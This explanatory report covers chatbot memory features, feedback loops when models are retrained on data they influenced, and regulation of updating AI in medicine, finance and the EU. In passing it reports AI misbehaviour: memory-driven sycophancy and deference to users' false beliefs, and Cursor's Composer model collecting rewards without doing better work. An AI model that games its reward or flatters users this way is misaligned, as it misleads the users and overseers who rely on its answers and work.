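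A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), found fewer entries per person. It analysed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and counted 7,051 memory updates, about seven per user or four for every 100 conversations. Dash and colleagues' figures work out at about 26 per user. The larger study required only 11 messages from each participant, which may explain much of the difference, and some of its conversations may be older than the memory feature.

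Both studies counted only the individual notes that ChatGPT saved during a chat, not the summaries it builds in the background. Zaman and Hoque collected their data in February 2026, before OpenAI made those summaries the basis of its new system. The counts therefore understate how much ChatGPT stored at the time and are a poor guide to how much it stores now.

### Who writes the notes, and what is in them?

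ChatGPT wrote nearly all the notes without being asked. Dash and colleagues put the share at 96%, and Zaman and Hoque put it at just over 95%. Both studies searched the user's message just before each update for words such as "remember" or "save", and the larger study also allowed for misspellings and several languages. This method would probably miss a request such as "from now on, use metric units", so the true share may be a little lower. These users had also left memory on, which is weak consent to notes they didn't ask for.

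Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in the user's context. The other 16% weren't necessarily false, since a reasonable inference can go beyond what someone typed. The 65 people with notes had about 32 each, so a typical user would have had about five that weren't directly grounded.

OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked, but 35% of the participants had health information in their notes. Figures like this are approximate because Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the entries, and it agreed with human annotators an average of 74% of the time on a sample of 100.

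Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. For example, if someone asks about a bad headache after a long week, ChatGPT might save the note "User suffers from migraines." That note could affect advice about exercise, travel or medicines for years, even though the question was about one evening. Claude doesn't save health information by default, which avoids this problem, but a user with diabetes has to mention it in each new chat or change the setting.

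### What memory does to the answers

Memory clearly helps when a question depends on something the user said earlier. In OpenAI's own example, a diver asks what equipment would let a camera control an underwater flash automatically. ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but recommends a specific part when it can use the diver's camera and flash models from memory.

Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives results from OpenAI's internal tests of its 2025 and 2026 systems.

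| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The largest gain was in handling the passage of time, where the failure rate fell by almost half. The newer system still failed about one test in four. These tests use questions that need memory, so they don't show how much ordinary chats improve. They also compare two memory systems, and if OpenAI changed the underlying model between the tests, some of the gain may come from that.

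Memory can also make a model more likely to agree with its user. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update changed the model's weights and so made it flatter everyone, but a stored note can have a similar effect on the answers one person receives. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five language models and counted how often the user's beliefs led a model away from the correct answer. The memory systems increased sycophancy compared with giving the models the earlier conversation itself, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from a conversation.

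One plausible explanation is that extraction discards the chatbot's replies. Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure colds, and the chatbot explains that they don't. The saved note might say only "User believes antibiotics cure colds." When the user later asks what to take for a cold, the model's input includes the mistake but not the correction.

*PersistBench* (2026) describes three ways this happens. A model may repeat a belief from its notes, flatter the user's view of themselves, or defer to an opinion because the notes describe the user as an expert. The questions were about objective matters, and nobody pressed the model to agree. But the researchers deliberately filled the notes with false or extreme views, so this stress test can't measure how often ordinary notes cause the problem.

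*OP-Bench* (2026) found that answers with memory contained more agreement, hedging and deference, whatever the user's background. More sophisticated memory systems also tended to personalise too much. Part of the effect may come from the test's instructions to use the person's memory and personality, when relevant, to make answers "personalized and engaging". *Recalling Too Well* measured wrong answers, which are more serious than a deferential tone.

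### More notes, more chances to go wrong

There is a simple reason to expect trouble as notes accumulate. Suppose each irrelevant note has a 2% chance of influencing an answer. If the notes act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

where *n* is the number of irrelevant notes. This gives 18% for ten notes, 45% for 30 and 87% for 100. Better selection could lower the 2%, and a background process could merge or delete old notes, so a real assistant need not get worse at this rate. The benchmarks test prepared histories instead of following an assistant's real users for months, so they don't settle how large the effect is in practice.

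The evidence for agents is similarly mixed. The agents in *Learning on the Job* benefited from stored notes, but those notes came with verdicts and corrections that helped separate good lessons from bad ones. Personal assistants often lack this feedback, because many users never say whether a restaurant suggestion was good. A coding agent that worked on the same project for a year would probably also collect contradictory facts as the software changed. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* found that ordinary retrieval often gave outdated answers in that situation.

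### One wrong note

OpenAI uses an out-of-date note to illustrate the weakness of older memory systems. The example below follows OpenAI's outline and adds details of storage and correction.

1. A Californian on a work trip types, "I'm in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight." The software saves the note "User is in Singapore." At this point the note is correct.
2. The user flies home. Nothing in the old system changes the note.
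3. Weeks later, the user asks for takeaway food that is still open tonight. The question doesn't mention a place, so the software adds the note to the input. ChatGPT gives the time as 5:19 on Sunday morning and lists restaurants in Singapore that are open all night.
4. The user replies, "I'm in California." The next answer is fine because the correction is now part of the conversation. If the software doesn't also change the note, the next new chat starts with Singapore again.
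5. The user deletes the conversation about dinner in Singapore. The note survives because ChatGPT stores it separately.
6. The user finds the note in the settings and deletes it. New chats no longer receive it.

A mistake stored in memory can affect many conversations instead of one. If this user asks three questions a week that depend on location and takes eight weeks to find the false note, it can spoil 24 answers. The restaurants make that error obvious, but a false note that the user is a beginner at programming could make explanations too simple for months without anything looking wrong.

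ChatGPT can now show a list of sources below a personalised answer, which makes it easier to find a bad note. OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the response. Memory can also affect web searches, so a wrong location in memory could lead ChatGPT to the wrong pages.

Inferences can be wrong from the start. In an example from Google (2026), a man has hundreds of photos taken at a golf course, and Gemini might conclude that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son. Google suggests that he tell Gemini, "I don't like golf." That would stop suggestions for golf holidays, but it might also make Gemini less likely to mention his son's next tournament, because it doesn't explain why he has the photos.

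Claude and Gemini both let users import memories from other assistants, so a person who switches because of bad answers may import the incorrect memory that caused them.

### Does this count as learning?

Transformer argues that memory features don't count as continual learning, and compares a chatbot with memory to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. He can check his notes, but they don't make him better at anything. Gradient Flow uses a broader definition of continual learning that includes saved memories. OpenAI also describes memory as helping ChatGPT "learn your preferences".

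It is fairly reasonable to call this learning if the word refers to behaviour. The hearing-aid user gets a better answer in June because of something she said in March, and the improvement lasts. Requiring changed weights would also exclude some methods that engineers already call learning, such as the bandit algorithm that chooses between headlines, which stores only counts of views and clicks.

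But storing a fact is different from learning a skill. In the *CLaaS* tests, training the weights made a chatbot much better at following its rules, while adding past examples to its input didn't help. In *Learning on the Job*, however, stored lessons made some previously unsolved tasks solvable. Notes seem to work best when a frozen model already has the necessary ability and lacks only a fact or a procedure.

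Space in the input is also limited. Transformer reports that an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, can take in about two million tokens, or 25 novels. Someone who exchanges 5,000 tokens a day with a chatbot would fill that in 400 days. Software therefore has to select or summarise what to include, and it has to process the same notes again in every chat that uses them. Gradient Flow reports that several startups hope to save money by moving frequently used information into the model's weights.

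If ChatGPT saves a note that a user is vegetarian, the note changes that user's dinner suggestions, and deleting it and its sources largely undoes the change. A change to the model's weights can affect every user and is harder to undo selectively. Counting saved notes as retraining would make models that update themselves seem far more common than they are.

If users of personal accounts leave the model-improvement setting on, OpenAI may train its models on remembered information as well as chats. A note that ChatGPT wrote about someone could then influence the weights of a later version, and deleting the note after that training would not undo its effect.

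## What goes wrong when a model is retrained on data it helped to create?

A model's outputs often shape the data that engineers later use to retrain it. If a model blocks a payment, for example, engineers never find out whether the customer was honest. Cursor's Composer model learned to collect rewards without doing better work. Such feedback loops can make retraining harmful, even when the model would also get worse without retraining.

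### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose a town has one patrol officer and two districts with the same amount of crime. District A starts with 12 recorded crimes and district B with 10, a difference that could easily be luck. Each day, software sends the officer to the district with more recorded crimes. The officer finds a crime on half of all visits, and nobody records crime in the other district.

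| Day | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| 100 | 62 | 10 | 86% |
| 200 | 112 | 10 | 92% |

After 200 days, the records make A look 11 times as dangerous as B. More data doesn't correct this, because all of it comes from A.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied a less extreme rule: the officer visits each district with a probability equal to its share of the records. They analysed a mathematical model and ran simulations, but did not measure a real deployment. If both districts have equal crime, each one's long-run share of patrols is random, with odds that depend only on the starting records. If A started with 12 records and the other district with 10, A's share would end up between about 44% and 65% in two-thirds of cases. If each district started with one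 record, every split would be equally likely.

If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols, but this can take a very long time. Without random variation, if both districts started with ten records, the second would need more than 300 billion recorded crimes to reach a 90% share. Discarding old records speeds this up greatly, because each new record then counts for more. In a simulation based on Oakland, California, where each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, one area ended up with all the patrols although it had only 56.7% of the estimated drug use in the two areas compared.

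Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they come in no matter where the officer is. If these reports match true crime and count as much as the officer's own records, the researchers' formula gives the same Oakland area about 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too many. Real reports may be less accurate, and they may depend on where police already patrol.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A and finds a crime on a tenth of visits, the records contain 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software then keeps only 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, which leaves nine each. In simulations, this correction brought patrols close to the true crime rates.

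### When repeated retraining settles down

Predictions that affect what they predict are called performative. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of repeatedly retraining such a model. They call a model stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model.

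Imagine a video feed that promotes videos it expects to become popular. Without promotion, 70% of promising videos succeed. If the model predicts a success rate of *q*, promotion changes the actual rate to

0.70 + 0.2 × (q − 0.50)

A model trained before any promotion predicts that 70% of the videos will succeed, and 74% do. After retraining, it predicts 74%, and 74.8% succeed. Further rounds bring both numbers to 75%, the stable point.

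Retraining converges here because each change in the model causes a much smaller change in the next one. The general result has three conditions. The measure of error must have a single minimum and curve upwards around it by at least γ. Its slope must change at a rate of at most β. The data must also respond weakly enough to the model, with a sensitivity ε below γ/β. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails. For example, a traffic app could predict a jam, send all the drivers elsewhere and so prevent it. The retrained app would then predict a clear road, drivers would fill it, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely.

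A stable model may not have the lowest prediction error. At the stable point in the video example, the average squared error is 0.1875. If the model instead predicted 83.3%, promotion would raise the success rate to 76.7%, and the error would fall to 0.1833. The predictions would be too high, but they would make the outcome easier to predict. Ordinary retraining treats the data as fixed, so it would not find this model. Users might not want it anyway, because a lower error doesn't mean better videos.

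Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, the stable model is close to the best one when predictions have little effect on the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) reports that when the effect is stronger, the stable model can be the worst one available. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is unrealistic over long periods because of drift.

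### Hospital alerts that work

A medical model that gives useful warnings can spoil the data used to retrain it. Suppose a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die, and doctors save the patient. The hospital's records then show dangerous test results followed by survival. A model retrained on many such cases may underestimate how dangerous those results are.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this kind of retraining with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. One model predicted deaths in intensive care and was set to catch 90% of them. In the mildest scenario, where 5% of its correct alerts saved a life, one retraining raised the share of survivors who triggered a false alarm from 56% to 73%.

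That result is near the top of the range. In the published version of the study, this share, called specificity, fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly judged to be safe would die of neglect. If one patient in ten would otherwise die, this assumption changes about four outcomes per 1,000 patients, almost as many as the successful alerts do, so some of the damage may come from neglect.

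Evidence from a working hospital tool suggests a smaller effect. CHARTwatch has predicted which patients will deteriorate at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) simulated retraining it, using a survey of clinicians and a review of charts for 100 consecutive alerts. In the scenario closest to actual use, 10% of correct alerts prevented harm. Each retraining lowered AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, by less than 2%, though the losses added up over time.

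False alarms can cause the opposite problem. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. If doctors trust it and switch from treatment to comfort care, the patient may die, and the records then confirm the prediction. In simulations on 31,269 intensive-care stays, false alarms increased as the team kept updating the model, and a model left unchanged since 1997 did better than the updated one. Online learning from only the newest data did worst because it had no older, correct records to offset the false ones. Without the feedback loop, updating was clearly better than leaving the model unchanged.

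This was deliberately a worst case. About 10% of the patients died, and the model started with a false alarm rate of 20%. If doctors followed every prediction, 180 of every 1,000 patients would die because of false alarms, on top of the 100 who would have died anyway. A hospital would surely notice deaths almost tripling. False alarms rose more slowly when the simulated doctors trusted the model less. But AUC could stay steady in the simulations while false alarms increased, so a team that monitored only AUC would miss the problem.

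One model can also spoil the data used to train another. In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, a warning tool for kidney injury prevented some later deaths. A new model trained on the resulting records to predict deaths had a specificity of 58% instead of 63%, even when only 5% of the kidney alerts worked. A hospital that never retrains its models can therefore still have this problem when it builds a new one.

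### Recommendations and house prices

Recommendation feeds seem likely to have strong feedback loops, because a video that nobody sees can't get clicks. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Mansoury and colleagues on how recommenders can favour already popular items, reduce variety and make users' tastes more alike. It also cites Sinha and colleagues, who found stronger bias in data from services that had used a recommender from the start.

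The evidence on narrowing is mixed. *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen et al., 2014) studied the film site MovieLens. The films the site recommended became slightly less varied over time, but viewing narrowed less among people who followed the recommendations than among those who ignored them. Some narrowing may come from users learning what they like. A feed that sometimes tries little-tested items, as bandit algorithms do, should be less prone to narrowing.

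House prices provide some evidence from a real deployment. Adam and colleagues describe a 2020 analysis by Malik of the Zestimate, Zillow's public estimate of a home's value. Malik found that the estimates amplified pricing errors, and in particular that overestimates pushed prices up. If a buyer pays more because the Zestimate is too high, the sale price then seems to confirm the estimate.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

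Retraining can also change decisions about individuals even without a feedback loop. The share of cases on which the old and new models disagree is called predictive churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) compares a model that is 90% accurate with a successor that is 91% accurate. If the new model corrects some old errors and makes no new ones, 1% of predictions change. If the two models make errors on entirely different cases, 19% change, so a bank that gained one point of accuracy could reverse almost a fifth of its loan decisions.

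Much of the churn comes from borderline cases. When a shop refuses orders that score 0.8 or more, a tiny change in the model's weights can move an order from 0.79 to 0.81. Even a different random starting point for training can do this. Two models that are each wrong 5% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of cases, so accuracy limits churn. But accuracy alone doesn't reveal how much churn there is, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) explains.

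*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) measured churn in models that predict weeks of dangerously high blood sugar, using data from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. Between one retraining and the next, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped. But models with nearly equal performance disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions, so the choice among them was fairly arbitrary.

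About 5.4% of patients from lower-income households had unstable predictions, compared with 3.6% from higher-income ones. Retraining on all past data raised average AUC from about 0.61 to 0.65, so never retraining would have avoided the flips but forgone this improvement. These models were weak, and fewer predictions could flip with more accurate ones.

Before a release, a team can find many of the predictions that retraining is likely to flip by training one extra model on a resampled version of the same data and checking where the two models disagree. On eight chemistry datasets, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that this disagreement predicted flips better than a single model's own uncertainty did. The paper presents one extra model as enough, but reviewing the 30% of cases ranked most fragile by this method caught a share of the flips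 10 to 24 percentage points lower than reviewing the top 30% from a ten-model ranking. That gap is substantial if each flip affects a patient.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a standard example of online learning gone wrong, but the public record doesn't establish that its weights changed. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and apologised two days later, after the bot had posted racist and sexist messages. In *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, Vanian (2016) writes that Tay was meant to learn more about language from each person it chatted with. Ingram (2016) calls it an experiment in "real-time machine learning" and quotes Microsoft's explanation: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

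Tay's "learning" could mean that its weights changed, or that it saved phrases and reused them with other people. Some of the worst posts may have involved no learning, because users could tell Tay to repeat what they typed. According to *Tay AI Chatbot*, an online article, it is unclear whether this was a built-in feature or something Tay had learned. Repetition doesn't explain other posts, such as Tay's answer when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened: "It was made up." That reply could have come from online learning, stored text or the original training data.

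Comparing Tay's weights from before and after the launch would show whether the model had updated itself, but Microsoft has described the learning only in general terms. Tay is good evidence that hostile users can quickly get a chatbot to post terrible things, but much weaker evidence about online learning, especially since Grok produced similar posts in 2025, apparently in part because of its instructions and the posts it was answering.

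### Safeguards for releasing a retrained model

The usual safeguards address different problems, so a team that adopts only one may still release a harmful update.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random traffic that the model doesn't control | Missing outcomes, such as whether a blocked order was honest | Costs money, and may be unethical in medicine |
| Corrected labels | Outcomes that the model changed, or records that depend on where people looked | Requires a record of how people used each prediction |
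| Comparison with the old model | Lower accuracy and churn | Misleading if the test data has the same bias |
| Gradual release | Sudden failures that offline tests miss | Too short to reveal slow feedback loops |
| Rollback | A bad version already in use | Restores the weights but not the data |

A shop can often afford to approve some blocked orders at random. Suppose its model blocks 20 orders a day, two of them fraudulent. If the shop approves one of the 20 at random each day, then every ten days it lets through about one extra fraudulent order and nine honest ones it would have lost. When engineers retrain the model, they count each of these approved orders 20 times to represent the ones that stayed blocked as well.

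Hospitals can't easily withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients. Ordinary records are more convenient for monitoring, but *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* (2023) warns that the model may itself be a major source of bias in them. Chen (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, offers a partial solution that uses an earlier randomised trial to estimate or put bounds on the effect of an updated model. It works only under certain conditions, because the effect also depends on how much users trust the model.

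Correcting medical labels is difficult too. The simplest method is to leave out patients who triggered an alert. This was the most effective practical method in Adam and colleagues' simulations of false alarms, but it didn't fully repair the damage in Vaid and colleagues' simulations. If a model catches 90% of deaths, leaving out everyone it flagged removes 90% of the deaths from the new data. Vaid and colleagues also tried giving the model data on whether staff had already acted on an alert for each patient, but the model relied too heavily on that information. They recommend that hospitals start recording how and when staff act on predictions.

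A comparison with the old model should include overall accuracy, the number of changed decisions and the rate of each kind of error. Evidently AI, which sells monitoring software, warns that without solid evaluation a team may replace its model with a worse one. Engineers can reduce the number of changed decisions by training the new model to stay close to the old one's predictions, though this may preserve some of the old mistakes.

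Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, in which it makes predictions that clinicians don't see. Adam and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that this can reveal poor accuracy but not a feedback loop, because hidden predictions can't change anyone's treatment. A gradual release does affect treatment, but a two-week trial would end before engineers retrained the model on the results.

After a rollback, the patrol records from district A and the hospital records of averted deaths are still in the database, and the next retraining will use them unless somebody corrects or removes them.

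## Which laws and tests assume that a system stays fixed?

Hospitals and banks sometimes need a regulator or an outside assessor to approve a retrained model before they release it, even if it passes their own checks, because approval usually covers one version of a product. This requirement protects people from untested updates, but it can also keep an outdated model in use.

### Locked medical devices

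The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A maker generally has to file a new submission to change the device significantly. Most makers therefore lock the model, which means its weights stay fixed until they release a new version. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues describe AI devices on the market as "generally locked" in *AEGIS* (2026).

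Locked devices get new versions. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026, but only 1,195 distinct devices after merging entries with the same maker and a similar name. Most of the other 419 authorisations are probably for later versions of devices already on the list.

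Few of these updates seem to involve retraining. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined 416 devices using records up to July 2023. Makers had updated 101 of them but reported retraining on new data for only six (1.4% of the 416). More often they added functions, for example by extending a wrist-fracture detector to ankles and elbows. The median wait for an update was 17 months.

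The 1.4% figure may be too low. Makers of another 22 devices reported changing the model without explaining how, and if all of them had retrained the model, the share would be 6.7%. The records also leave out changes too small to need a new submission, and the count ended just as the FDA began to authorise plans that make retraining easier.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

Since 2022, US law has let makers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the FDA authorises it, the maker can carry out the planned changes without another submission. The FDA's guidance, which isn't binding, recommends three parts:

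1. A description of each planned change, such as retraining on images from a new brand of scanner. It should give the expected frequency of updates, and specify whether software or people will put them into effect and whether every customer will get the same version.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. If an update fails and the maker can't resolve the problem, it must record the failure and not release the update.
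3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of these changes, including how the maker will reduce the risks.

The changes must also stay within the device's intended use. A maker could plan to improve a lung-scan model, for example, but not to turn it into a test for heart disease.

The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with the original device as well as the previous version, because small losses could add up. If each update could lower the share of sepsis cases caught by 1.5 percentage points and still pass, ten updates could lower it from 72% to 57%.

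Afdideh and colleagues built software that guards against this by comparing every version with a fixed reference. Their first sepsis model caught 72.3% of cases, and a version retrained with added data from another hospital caught 70.2%. That was above the minimum of 66% but more than 1.5 points below the reference, so the software sent the update for clinical review. The thresholds were illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify them by the harm that missed cases cause.

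The maker of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has used a plan to update it without having to file a new submission. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The maker made sure no patient's data appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version did no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients.

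### How many devices have a plan?

Few makers have used this option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

In radiology, the largest field for AI devices, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 AI devices with these plans in FDA data up to April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025, so use of the plans is growing from a very low level. The count may be slightly off, because the FDA's public database did not match the individual device summaries for nine of the 34.

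The public summaries of these radiology plans didn't include a drift threshold that would trigger retraining or any continuous performance monitoring. The full plans may contain both, but a hospital that buys the device can't tell from the summary when to expect an update.

In June 2026, the FDA put a type of image-measuring software "with predetermined change control plan" into its moderate-risk class (FDA, 2026). This new category may make it easier for makers of similar software to get a plan authorised.

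A plan can in principle cover automatic updates, but the FDA promises only to consider such proposals and suggests that makers limit how far the software can change itself. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". None of these counts includes a figure for authorised devices that update their own model weights in use, and the number is probably very small. Some insulin pumps come close to doing this. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with the user's body weight and keeps adapting its doses to that person's glucose readings, without retraining a model that other patients share.

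### What locking protects, and what it costs

Retraining can improve a model at a new hospital but make it worse at the original one, which is why a hospital might want it and a regulator might distrust it. Wu and colleagues trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from one hospital, then retrained them on 5,000 images from another. A model trained on images from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland had an AUC of only 0.645 at a Boston hospital. Retraining on Boston images raised this to 0.883 but lowered the model's AUC on the original hospital's patients from 0.835 to 0.691.

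Across six such pairings, retraining raised AUC at the new hospital by 0.075 on average and lowered it at the old one by 0.176. Locking the model would have prevented both changes. A careful maker would probably see a smaller loss, because the researchers fine-tuned only on the new images, and mixing in old ones usually reduces forgetting. A maker could give each hospital its own version, which a change control plan can allow, but it would then have to test and monitor many models instead of one.

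A locked model can also get worse without the regulator finding out. When sepsis alerts surged in 2020, nurses were the first to notice. The FDA's database collects reports of adverse events, and Afdideh and colleagues point out that a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as one.

The simple rule for choosing a retraining interval, T = √(2c/d), shows roughly how approval costs can delay retraining. With a cost (c) of $2,000 per retraining and a daily loss that grows by $10 a day (d), the best interval is 20 days. If each retraining also needs a new submission that raises the cost to $200,000, the best interval becomes 200 days, and the average loss from the model's age rises from $100 to $1,000 a day. Under these rules, even a company that chooses the best interval will leave its customers with an older model. A plan that moves most of the cost to the first approval would shorten the interval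 again, if the maker can predict which changes it will need.

### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

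Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after release isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk of biased outputs affecting future inputs, the feedback loop that distorts patrol records and hospital data.

For example, a lender could document that its credit model retrains every month on newly repaid and defaulted loans, and that a new version goes into service only if its error rates for each age group stay within set limits. Monthly updates within those limits would probably not need a new assessment. The model might need one if the lender added social media data that it hadn't planned for, and would certainly need one if the lender started using the model to screen job applicants, because the purpose would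 be different.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a provider must document about planned changes. "Retrain on new data when accuracy falls" might be too vague, while a list of exact settings could be out of date within a year.

Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has its own rules on changes, so a planned update that passes under the AI Act can still need a review as a device change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead makers to sell devices with static models. The reform would introduce change control plans like the American ones. These would help only with changes that a maker can foresee when it applies, and foreseeing changes is often difficult for new kinds of AI.

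None of these duties on high-risk systems apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment delayed the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, by 16 months to December 2, 2027. AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices, has until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment mainly postponed them.

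The Act could also discourage some updates. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Ordinary retraining might not count as a design change, but replacing an old credit model with a better type of model probably would. A lender that wants to avoid the paperwork therefore has a reason to keep its old model.

### Banks and their supervisors

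Credit scoring is high-risk under the AI Act, but fraud detection isn't, so a payment company could retrain its fraud model every night without a conformity assessment.

Banks also face older rules on the models they use to calculate how much capital they must hold. In the EU, a bank needs its supervisor's permission to make a material change to such a model, and must report smaller ones. These rules work well enough for a model that changes once a year. In a 2021 consultation, the German supervisors BaFin and the Bundesbank raised the problem that frequent adaptation makes it hard to tell routine maintenance from a change that needs approval. Twelve small monthly updates could change a model as much as one large revision, even if none of them is material by itself.

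In 2021, five US regulators asked financial firms how they manage the risks of "dynamic updating," the regulators' term for AI that updates on its own, sometimes without human interaction. The question shows that regulators took the possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence that many banks had such models.

Later surveys don't settle how common self-updating systems are. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that 2% of AI uses in UK finance involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure doesn't measure updating, since a model with frozen weights can approve loans without any human involvement. The Reserve Bank of India's figure for periodic retraining is more relevant, but it doesn't separate automatic releases from those that a person approves.

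### Testing a language model that keeps changing

Regulators have less experience with language models. The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. Developers and outside testers run safety tests on general-purpose models before release, but each test covers a particular combination of weights, instructions, tools and inputs.

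Much of what changes later is the input. Ahmed and colleagues found that one outdated document can overturn most of a model's correct answers, a weakness that a test without documents would miss. A chatbot tested with an empty memory may become more agreeable after it has saved notes about its user. Edited instructions can have an even wider effect because they reach every user at once.

Testers can't try every combination of features, documents and notes. A product with ten on/off features has 1,024 configurations before anyone adds a document or a note. It is more practical to test the model with deliberately misleading documents and notes, and to limit what the surrounding software lets it do. Developers can then repeat a smaller set of tests after each change of instructions.

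Even changes to the weights can come too fast for thorough testing. At its fastest pace, Cursor releases a new Composer checkpoint every five hours, so up to 67 could come out during a full safety evaluation that took two weeks. Shorter tests can keep up, but they can miss problems like Composer's excessive clarifying questions.

The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes retesting. Signatories agree to update a model's safety report when its capabilities change materially, for example through further training or access to new tools. For their most capable models, they generally have to update it at least every six months. This is more realistic than a single test before release, but developers still have to judge which changes are material. A developer might reassess a model when launching a memory feature, but is unlikely to do so as millions of users fill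 that memory with notes.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original training. This is a reasonable way to identify major retraining. But a company could change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal through new documents, saved notes or edited instructions without getting any closer to the threshold, because none of these require training.
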